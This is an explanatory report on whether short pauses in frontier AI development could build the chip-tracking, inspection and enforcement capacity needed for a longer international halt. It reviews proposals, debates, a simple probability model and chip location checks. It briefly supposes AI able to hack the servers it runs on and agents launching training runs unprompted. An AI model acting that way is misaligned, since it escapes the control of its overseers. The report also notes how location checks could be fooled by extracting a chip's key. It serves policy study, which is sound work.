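# Short AI pauses as a way to build verification and enforcement capacity

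## What a pause is and what it takes to check one

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to some part of the work of building more capable AI models. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Proponents usually argue that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to control them. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) described the mood in the industry in September 2026 as a sense that models were helping researchers build better models faster and faster, safety measures kept failing, and governments lagged behind both.

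A gentler proposal is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need, and in September the heads of several of those companies called for a slowdown. None of them had a tested way for one country to check that another had slowed down. Some people who favour a much longer pause think a brief one would help develop one.

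### How developers build a frontier model

Progress in AI depends mainly on data, algorithms and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Analysts commonly count the chips, which are specialised processors, in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip.

Training produces a model through an automated process that adjusts its weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. Developers begin with pre-training, a very large run on a huge body of text and other data. They then do post-training, which consists of further rounds that build particular skills such as coding or using a computer. The size of a run, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

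Before committing thousands of chips to a run, researchers try out ideas on smaller models. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 models took fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need many more chips.

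Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. Chips process every request from customers and from the developer's own staff, who increasingly use models to write code and carry out research. A workload is any job that chips are running, such as training a model, answering requests or testing an idea. One data centre may switch between several kinds of workload.

Limiting the size of training runs would not fully stop AI progress, because a run of the same size yields a better model each year if algorithms and data keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts both training and research. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants development halted. It would forbid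 any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's R1, a model that predates the draft. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

### The kinds of pause

A pause on training stops all new training runs, or only those above a stated size. Customers would notice little at first, because existing models would keep working. Unless the rules also covered research, researchers could still test ideas on a small scale, and they would have improvements ready when the pause ended.

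A pause on internal use stops a company from using a new model internally, especially to build the next one. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (guest article, AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests partial versions, such as limiting how long AI agents may work unattended, monitoring how much compute goes to internal inference, and barring agents from launching training runs themselves. A pause on internal use is hard to check from outside the company because a model doing research and a model answering customers are both doing inference.

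A pause on public release is far easier to observe, because anyone can see whether the product is on sale. It may protect the public from misuse of a new model. But the developer can keep training and can use the unreleased model to speed up its own research, so a release pause by itself does little to stop frontier capabilities from advancing.

Who pauses also matters. When a single company pauses, its rivals carry on, and Leicht thinks that even if the rest of the industry agreed to pause, one major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. Companies that try to pause together may face problems under competition law.

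A single country can bind all the companies on its territory, but foreign companies can catch up while it pauses. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might provide around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The six months may be too low. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has done. As the gap closes, there is less left to absorb, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. This result is theoretical, and the longer lead is still temporary, so a stop of many years requires an agreement between countries.

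The last distinction is length, and the rest of the argument depends on it. A short pause here means stopping a defined part of frontier AI development for anywhere from weeks to about a year, with an agreed end or review date. A long halt lasts years, or until developers meet stated safety conditions. The draft treaty would impose a long halt, which its drafters think might have to last decades.

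Longer pauses need more checking. A government that cheats throughout a six-week pause gains about six weeks of progress, so its partners might accept fairly limited checks in return for a quick agreement. Cheating throughout a ten-year halt could give it a decisive lead, and rivals are unlikely to rely on its promise alone.

### Verification, enforcement and four requirements

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any process or tool that gives one party to an agreement greater confidence that another is complying, typically by detecting violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, distinguishing monitoring, which reveals what chips are doing, from verification, which proves that a claim about them is true. This report uses the broader definition.

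Enforcement is the set of powers and penalties used to punish or stop a breach. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a hall is verifying, while an official who uses legal authority to cut the hall's power is enforcing. In the following sections, "capacity" means the tools, staff, legal powers and procedures for both jobs.

Nearly every scheme starts with the chips because they are easier to track than algorithms or ideas. Anyone can copy an algorithm without leaving a trace, and people can carry ideas across borders in their heads. Frontier chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and only a handful of firms can make them. A long halt that works through chips would need four things.

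**Knowing where the chips are.** The parties have to find the chips that already exist and keep track of new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the industry. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Knowing the owner doesn't reveal where a chip is, though, and Epoch's catalogue of facilities accounted for only 15% of the chips. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with subpoenas and intelligence services could surely do better, though it is uncertain by how much.

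**Knowing what the chips are doing.** An inspector cannot tell from a list of locations whether a hall is training a forbidden model or answering customers. The inspector would want to confirm fairly specific claims, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives some examples: that a set of chips is doing only inference, that the model running on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. (Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it has a stake in the demand for them.) No tool will cover everything. Scher, who favours a halt, treats clusters of about eight chips as effectively undetectable.

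**Being able to respond to a breach.** Detecting a breach deters nobody if there is no response. Responses are the least developed part of the technical literature. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis stops at detection and doesn't settle what the response should be or what would make it a deterrent. Gan includes responses and concludes that an agreement fails once enough monitoring to discourage cheating would cost either side more than the agreement is worth to it. By that reasoning, better monitoring tools help even when they catch no one, because they make deterrence cheaper.

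**The parties need enough trust to start.** They need not like each other, but each must believe that the other will let inspectors in and won't use its own inspectors mainly as spies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can hinge on whether the parties can verify it, yet much of the verification depends on access that only a political decision can grant. The politics did not look promising in September 2026. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for pacing as fearmongering, and President Trump had indicated he was not interested. Singer thinks Beijing's position could shift if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

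### Why nobody can check a long halt yet

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development before they could be used. The field has since grown from a tiny base. About forty people attended an early workshop on verifying AI treaties, the first of its kind according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

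Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they show only what each company already collects, and they miss chips that owners run on their own premises. A tamper-resistant meter built into each chip would be much more informative, but no working prototype existed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to carry them.

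Other methods avoid the wait for new chips by attaching equipment to existing ones, and engineers have started building and testing these. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia servers. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. These are real advances, but they are still very far from checking millions of chips controlled by a government that may want to cheat. As late as 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, that the mechanisms varied in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements would take further research and testing.

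In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that if governments signed a treaty to pause training today, enforcing it would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The author disclaims expertise, but the logic is sound and specialists share it. If inspectors cannot tell permitted workloads from forbidden ones, the remaining option is to allow none. A data centre that has been shut down is comparatively easy to check because it draws little power and gives off little heat. Where verification cannot give assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten also have operators switch the hardware off and inspectors confirm that it stays off.

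Switching off every chip that could train a dangerous model would be a crude way to verify a halt, because the same chips also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary users. A government that has to do this to prove its good faith will hesitate to sign an agreement. The main value of better verification tools is that they would let data centres restart during a halt, making it less disruptive and therefore more likely to happen.

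Guest writers in AI Frontiers argue that the United States and China could start with human inspectors rather than wait for verification tools. Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's AI companies, with physical access to the machines and read-only access to code, messages and records of what the chips had run. They point out that Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades. Scher and Thiergart partly agree, saying that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

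The argument has force, but the scheme requires giving up secrecy. Its proponents concede that tools to protect trade secrets while defeating a hostile state are not yet robust, but they argue that rival states can steal most of those secrets anyway. Perhaps they can, but knowingly giving a rival access to your research is a bigger step than suspecting it of theft. Judging whether a piece of code is forbidden research is also harder than counting warheads. And inspectors inside the known laboratories would not detect a hidden one, so the scheme still depends on an accurate account of the world's chips.

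Even so, the disagreement narrows what "not ready" means. Checking a halt while keeping data centres running and companies' secrets safe requires technology that may be years away. Human inspectors could check a halt without new technology, but this would require permission to enter, trained staff, agreed procedures, a register of chips, and agreement on what happens when an inspector finds something wrong. A three-month pause will not produce a new generation of chips. Could a pause of weeks or months put enough of the other requirements in place to make a long halt possible to check and enforce?

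## The argument that a short pause makes a longer one possible

Some supporters of a long halt to AI development think a short pause could help make it possible. In June 2026 the researcher Katja Grace made the case in a post addressed to people who want to pause at some point, but not yet. They tend to give some mix of four reasons: today's models aren't dangerous enough; a later pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with; the world will tolerate only a few months of pausing, so nobody should use them early; and if a pause came and no danger appeared, the public might turn against safety measures of every kind.

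Grace thought the opposite was at least as likely. Her reply comes down to this:

1. Pausing takes machinery. Nobody can stop at the exact moment they decide that stopping matters, because the means of stopping take time to build and AI keeps advancing in the meantime.
2. The machinery stays once somebody has built it, and people who have paused before will be better at it the next time.
3. Many people withhold support because they believe a pause is impossible. A first pause would show them that it isn't.

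So a pause now would greatly raise the chance of another one later, when more might depend on it.

The machinery is what earlier pages called capacity, and the belief that pausing is impossible reduces political will. Grace therefore claims that a single pause would increase both capacity and political will. She didn't specify how long it should last or what it should stop, and her argument is stronger for some pauses than for others.

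It is hard to dispute that a pause involving several countries requires the capacity to verify and enforce it. One government can act quickly against its own companies, as the US did in June 2026 when it suddenly restricted access to new models, though not their development. Agreements between governments take longer because campaigners have to win support, officials have to write rules and work out how to track chips, and the first round of negotiations may well fail. Even a short pause between countries would have to go through a quicker version of this process, so some capacity has to exist before the first pause can begin. Only the capacity that people add during the pause, or because of it, counts in its favour.

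Some parts of a verification and enforcement system last longer than others after a pause ends. A law stays in force until somebody repeals it, but a register of chips starts going out of date as soon as inspectors stop updating it, because owners keep buying and moving chips. The inspectors also find other jobs.

Some opponents worry that the verification and enforcement system built for a short pause would stay in place too long. In a 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* summarises, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on nuclear tests above ground. This may encourage people who want a long halt, but not a government that has agreed to three months. Officials who hear that a short pause is meant to make a long one possible have a reason to refuse both.

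How much a successful short pause would increase political will for a longer one depends on why people withhold support now. Grace thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to stop it, and seeing somebody stop it ought to change that. Other people oppose a pause because they don't expect AI to become dangerous soon, and a successful pause would give them no new evidence about the danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck. He expects it to shift as AI begins to transform people's lives and evidence of the risks builds up. If he is right, proof that a pause can happen would be one influence among several, and perhaps not the largest.

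A first attempt at a policy can increase a government's capacity to repeat it while reducing the political will to do so. During the Covid pandemic, governments learned how to get vaccines developed and produced very quickly, and that knowledge would help in another pandemic. They also imposed lockdowns that many people came to resent, and opponents have since had years to organise. A new lockdown might well be harder to impose today than in 2020, even though officials know more about how to run one. The comparison is loose, because an AI pause would disturb ordinary life far less.

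### The six-month pause of 2023

The idea of using a short pause to build institutions is older than Grace's post. An early version is in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its 31,810 signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not do so quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that companies could keep selling existing products and carry on with other AI research.

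The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Over the same period, developers would help policymakers build a governance system much faster than otherwise, including new regulators, a certification system, liability rules, and tracking of powerful AI systems and large pools of compute. A long halt would need similar tracking. The signatories also called for the pause itself to be "public and verifiable", but did not explain in the letter who would verify it or how.

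No major company paused. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) reported that by that September the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had convened emergency meetings. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, complained that no new laws had passed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist.

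Six months later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also pointed to some real progress by governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on safe AI at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act.

This history offers Grace little direct support. Because nobody paused, it doesn't show whether actually pausing changes minds. Governments built some capacity in the year after the letter, but they did so while AI development continued at full speed. It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter, since the success of ChatGPT had already caught their attention. Some of it was also easily undone, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

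Even people who thought AI might destroy the world had trouble defending the six-month pause. *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to argue for it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so a ban on training would barely affect them. Chips would also keep improving during the pause. When it ended, companies could start using all the better chips at once, and AI capabilities would jump suddenly instead of improving gradually over six months, when researchers could have studied the changes as they happened.

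One participant, David Manheim, proposed instead a pause that would last until governments had set up an agency to monitor frontier models, rather than until a set date. A commenter on Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly wrote that a pause would be useful only insofar as people used it to set up governance that reduced risk after it ended. Grace's argument is closer to these views than to a call for a plain six-month stop, and it too depends on somebody building something during the pause that would not otherwise exist.

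### Why waiting could make pausing harder

Grace argued mainly that an early pause would help a later one. In July, Dickens (2026) added in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that pausing may also get harder over time. He was arguing against the proposal to wait to pause until AI reaches roughly human level. Supporters of that proposal say AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and will be able to help with safety research afterwards.

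His first reason is money. Human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies would have more to lose from a pause and would lobby harder against it. Companies would also find it harder to judge the risk fairly. A developer at that point would be choosing between carrying on, with an uncertain chance of disaster, and stopping, with a certain loss of profit and the possibility that a rival causes the disaster anyway. Dickens doesn't expect anyone to reason well under that pressure. (This point applies mainly to a developer pausing alone.)

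He also doubts that AI would help safety research more than it helped everything else. A model that can speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, and probably by more, because progress on capabilities is easy to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable success. Finally, he thinks it unwise to rely on a plan that begins only after cheap artificial labour has upended the economy, because nobody knows what politics will look like by then.

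Carlsmith's argument about secrecy matters most for verification. If one person with a good model can do frontier research that once took a team of specialists, inspectors have fewer people to watch and fewer signs to look for. That person would still need chips to run the model, but perhaps not very many. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He notes that a pause would probably slow this progress and that automated research could speed it up. Either way, a register that covers 90% of the world's chips offers less protection each year that algorithms improve. Governments that wait may therefore need better capacity to get the same result.

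Dickens acknowledges a major counterargument, which is that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public may come to dislike it so much that political will outgrows commercial resistance. He hopes this happens but would not rely on it. Whether waiting helps or hurts depends on whether political will or commercial resistance grows faster, and nobody has a good way to forecast that.

### Saving the pause for later

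Carl Shulman made the best-known case for the rival view in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had not supported the 2023 letter, though he took the risk of extinction seriously. His main reason was that a month of delay is worth far more at some times than at others.

Shulman expects progress to accelerate enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI. That is also when AI might become able to hack the servers it runs on or undermine nuclear deterrence. Six months instead of two at that stage could decide whether developers get essential safety work done. Political momentum should also be greater by then, because the evidence would be much harder to dismiss. A pause today, especially a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity to pause then. The most cautious companies would also lose their influence by pausing now, because the least cautious ones would carry on.

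Grace used the term "pausing credit" for the assumption behind this view, which is that people can pause only so much, and any pausing they do now leaves less for later. Tom Davidson, another researcher, described it as having limited chips to spend. He did not think pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have produced anything useful. A rough guess in the same online exchange was that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help substantially with the problems people wanted time to solve.

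In the 2023 debate, the resulting strategy was called a "surgical pause". Suppose the leading developers are about to build dangerous AI and their nearest rivals are two years behind. Under this strategy, the leaders should stop just before the danger point and spend almost all of the two years on safety, with the best available models to experiment on. If they had already paused alone for six months, they would have perhaps a year and a half left.

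The limit in this example exists because the two years are a lead over rivals. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead, but if its rivals stop at the same time, it keeps the lead and has no need to ration it. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes "burning a lead", which one developer can do alone, from restraint that binds several developers. Shulman said that he too might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, since Shulman's objections apply most strongly to a voluntary or one-sided pause, and a short pause that built capacity for an international halt would almost have to be an agreed one.

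Even if this reply is right, countries outside the agreement would keep gaining, as would any member that cheated. Public patience is a separate limit that doesn't depend on anyone's lead. Davidson accepts that a pause today might make a future one more likely, but thinks it could also make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. Some campaigners reject the idea that support for a pause is a stock that gets used up, saying that it grows as people talk about a pause and that one victory makes the next easier. One reader of Grace's post put the odds that an early pause would help a later one at about fifty-fifty. It is hard to reach a much firmer estimate by argument alone, and the evidence on whether concern fades after a success comes from other fields.

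Another difficulty with saving the pause for later is that "later" may have arrived. In 2024, Shulman was speaking about a time when AI would be speeding up its own development, and the industry that Leicht and Singer described in September 2026 sounds much like that. Someone could accept all of Shulman's reasoning and conclude that the right time to pause is now or very soon.

The other is that a late pause depends on good timing. Its supporters concede that they may not know when dangerous AI is close, or how large the lead is, and they recommend caution about both. But stopping at the last safe moment requires the ability to stop at short notice. People who want to save the pause for later therefore need to build capacity early at least as much as Grace does, though they would prefer to do so without pausing first.

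### A model with two numbers

A small model helps show what the disagreement is about. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented to show how the parts interact.

Let *c* be the chance that, when a long halt is needed, there is enough capacity to verify and enforce it. Let *w* be the chance that there is enough political will to agree to it and bear the costs. An enforceable halt requires both, so its chance is *c* × *w*. If *c*₁ and *w*₁ are the values after a short pause, and *c*₀ and *w*₀ are the values at the same date without one, the pause helps when

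*c*₁ × *w*₁ > *c*₀ × *w*₀.

Suppose that capacity would be 0.4 after a kept pause and 0.2 without one. The pause doubles capacity, so it helps unless political will falls by half or more. If will would otherwise have been 0.5, it would have to drop to 0.25 to erase the gain. On these numbers Grace's argument looks very strong, and moderate complacency wouldn't weaken it much.

Now suppose that engineers and officials would have raised capacity to 0.3 without a pause. The pause then adds only a third to capacity, and a fall of a quarter in political will is enough to cancel the gain. The two cases differ only in how much people would have built without the pause, which is why the work already under way in 2026 matters so much to the argument.

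Because will and capacity are multiplied, extra capacity also adds little when will is low. Doubling capacity from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of a halt from 1% to 2% if will is 0.05, and from 10% to 20% if will is 0.5. If Carlsmith is right that political will is the first bottleneck, a pause that builds excellent inspection systems but leaves will very low has achieved little so far, though the systems might be useful later.

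### Why the pause has to be kept

So far the model has assumed that everyone keeps the pause. Let *r* be the chance that they do, and suppose the possible outcomes are these:

| | Capacity | Political will | Chance of an enforceable halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause kept | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pause broken | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| No pause | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

If the pause is kept, people become slightly complacent and will falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but the extra capacity more than makes up for it. A broken pause adds no lasting capacity and seriously damages will, because opponents can say that somebody tried a pause and it failed, so Grace's demonstration would have had the opposite effect.

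Attempting the pause is worthwhile if

0.18*r* + 0.09(1 − *r*) > 0.15,

which means that *r* must exceed two-thirds. A kept pause gains three percentage points and a broken one loses six, so the pause has to be more than twice as likely to hold as to fail. A one-in-three chance of failure is not especially pessimistic for a first agreement between rivals, so this is a demanding condition.

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

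| Change to the example | How likely the pause must be to hold |
|---|---|
| None | more than 67% |
| Will stays at 0.5 after a kept pause | more than 55% |
| Will rises to 0.6 after a kept pause, as Grace would expect | more than 40% |
| Capacity would be only 0.2 with no pause or a broken one | more than 33% |
| A kept pause raises capacity only to 0.35 | more than 89% |
| Will falls to 0.375 after a kept pause | even certainty only breaks even |

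The row with capacity at 0.35 matters because narrowing a pause, the obvious way to make it more reliable, also gives inspectors less to learn. A narrow pause might, for instance, cover only very large training runs at data centres that governments already know about. The less a pause adds, the more certain everyone must be that it will hold. But a narrow pause might also do less damage if it failed, which would reduce the certainty needed. *We're not ready*, a 2023 post, expresses a similar hesitation about a partial pause, though it would support the whole world pausing at once.

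The assumption that a breach always halves the chance of progress may also be too pessimistic. If inspectors caught the cheating quickly and the other parties responded, people might conclude that the system worked. If will after a broken pause were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the threshold would drop from two-thirds to one-half. A breach revealed by a leak a year later would presumably do much more harm.

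The parties also need to be able to show that they are obeying the rules. If every party stops but none can show that it has, each may suspect the others, and suspicion can damage political will almost as much as a real breach. So *r* is the chance that the parties keep the pause and can tell that the others have kept it. Some verification has to be ready at the start, and a first pause should cover only what the parties can already check reasonably well. This requirement is awkward for a policy meant to create verification, but not fatal, because a short pause needs less checking than a long halt.

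### What the model leaves out

Capacity and political will affect each other. Carlsmith notes that people are less likely to set up a system of restraint if they can foresee it failing. Good inspection tools should therefore make governments more willing to sign, and willing governments will pay for better tools. Strictly, the second number should be the chance of sufficient will given sufficient capacity, which is probably higher than the chance of sufficient will in general. This strengthens the case for a pause that goes well, but it also makes a failed pause look worse, because capacity and will could decline together.

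The model also leaves out the downsides of a pause. Companies would lose income, customers would wait longer for useful products, and any country outside the agreement would gain ground. Chips that accumulated during the pause could produce a burst of progress when it ended. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint may concentrate power in whoever runs it. A pause of a few weeks would have all of these downsides on a small scale, but the gains in the example are small too.

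However, the delay may be valuable in itself. Carlsmith compares the danger of AI that nobody can control with the deaths and other catastrophes that safe, very advanced AI might prevent if it came sooner. Under idealised conditions, he finds that a year's delay would need to lower that danger by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Proportionally, a three-month pause would need to lower it by 0.025 to 0.25 percentage points. Real pauses are messier, but somebody who thinks the danger is substantial could easily believe that three months of safety research would do that much. They would then have a reason to pause even if it did not change the chance of a later halt.

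Finally, the model contains one short pause followed by one chance at a long halt. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with agreed conditions for moving to the next. He lists strengthening the system of restraint as one possible use of the time gained. If governments took that approach, a disappointing first pause could still be useful, because officials could correct its faults before the next one.

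## Tracking AI chips

A long halt needs a list of the world's AI chips, and no government or international body has a complete one. Epoch could place only 15% of some 20.2 million frontier chips in a known building. To do better, officials would have to track chips from the factory onward and search for any that had dropped out of the records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry that would record everyone who has held each chip. Companies already hold much of the information it would need.

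### Factory and sales records

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory because so few companies can make them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. TSMC makes chips designed by Nvidia and other companies, which sell them to server makers and cloud companies. Each firm keeps its own accounts, so an auditor could compare the number of chips TSMC delivered with the numbers Nvidia sold and server makers installed.

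The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells a few dozen a year, so a treaty body could keep a list of the machines much more easily than a list of the chips. That list would limit how many chips a hidden factory could make in future, but it wouldn't help find chips already sold.

Governments could order companies to hand over several years of these records within weeks or months, but the records could be inaccurate. CSIS notes that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. In that case, TSMC's production figures could have been correct while the customer's name was false. For chips that Chinese firms make for themselves, the United States would want to audit the production figures, not just receive them.

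### Declarations and a first count

Next, owners would declare their chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to declare it. Officials would compare the declarations with sales records from chip designers and server makers, and ask any buyer who had declared nothing where the chips went.

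Scher and colleagues set the treaty's deadlines by how quickly a cluster could perform a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations:

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would register the biggest clusters first because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. These clusters also hold most of the chips, so officials could register most chips quickly, even though registering most clusters would take far longer.

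Inspectors then have to check that the declared chips are there. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips on an owner's list were missing, an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

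Sampling works well against an owner who declares chips and then moves them elsewhere. It does nothing about chips that nobody declared.

Smuggled chips would be harder to track because their owners would incriminate themselves by declaring them. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the Chinese government might not want to admit how many there were. The draft treaty would pay people who turn in their chips, but it would probably need an amnesty too.

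### Location checks

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has lost track of some of them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

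A location check would let officials track chips after the sale without visiting them. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a slow reply reveals very little about where the chip is.

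Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for commercial smugglers, but a government trying to hide a training run would have much greater resources.

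Software checks are already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring neoclouds (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool uses reply times and other data from servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is only about half a percent of Epoch's total. Nvidia will also send inspectors to customers' sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

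The Chip Security Act would go further by making the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). It may soon become law, because in early December congressional leaders were preparing to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

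Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes that version for allowing "periodic" on-site audits as one way to comply without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Owners who know when an inspector is coming can hide violations beforehand. The department could fix this in its own rules, and could also act before the deadline.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's new requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that the tool can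 withstand a state determined to defeat it.

A more serious objection is that the checks could become a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a deliberate back door, in which a researcher soon found a major flaw. Supporters reply that the Act only locates chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the Act does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This makes the Act easier to accept, but officials enforcing a halt could not use these checks to switch chips off.

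The Act is also one-sided, since it would give Washington information about American chips abroad but give Beijing none about chips in American data centres. China has denounced it and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The same technology could serve a mutual agreement, but China would probably not rely on readings from an American company's software unless it could examine that software. A system built to keep chips out of China may also be harder to present later as a neutral inspection tool.

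### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites and power records can reveal some undeclared sites. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues expect facilities with more than 10,000 H100 equivalents to stand out because of their electrical substations and waste heat. They propose that inspectors visit other places that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they haven't been converted into data centres.

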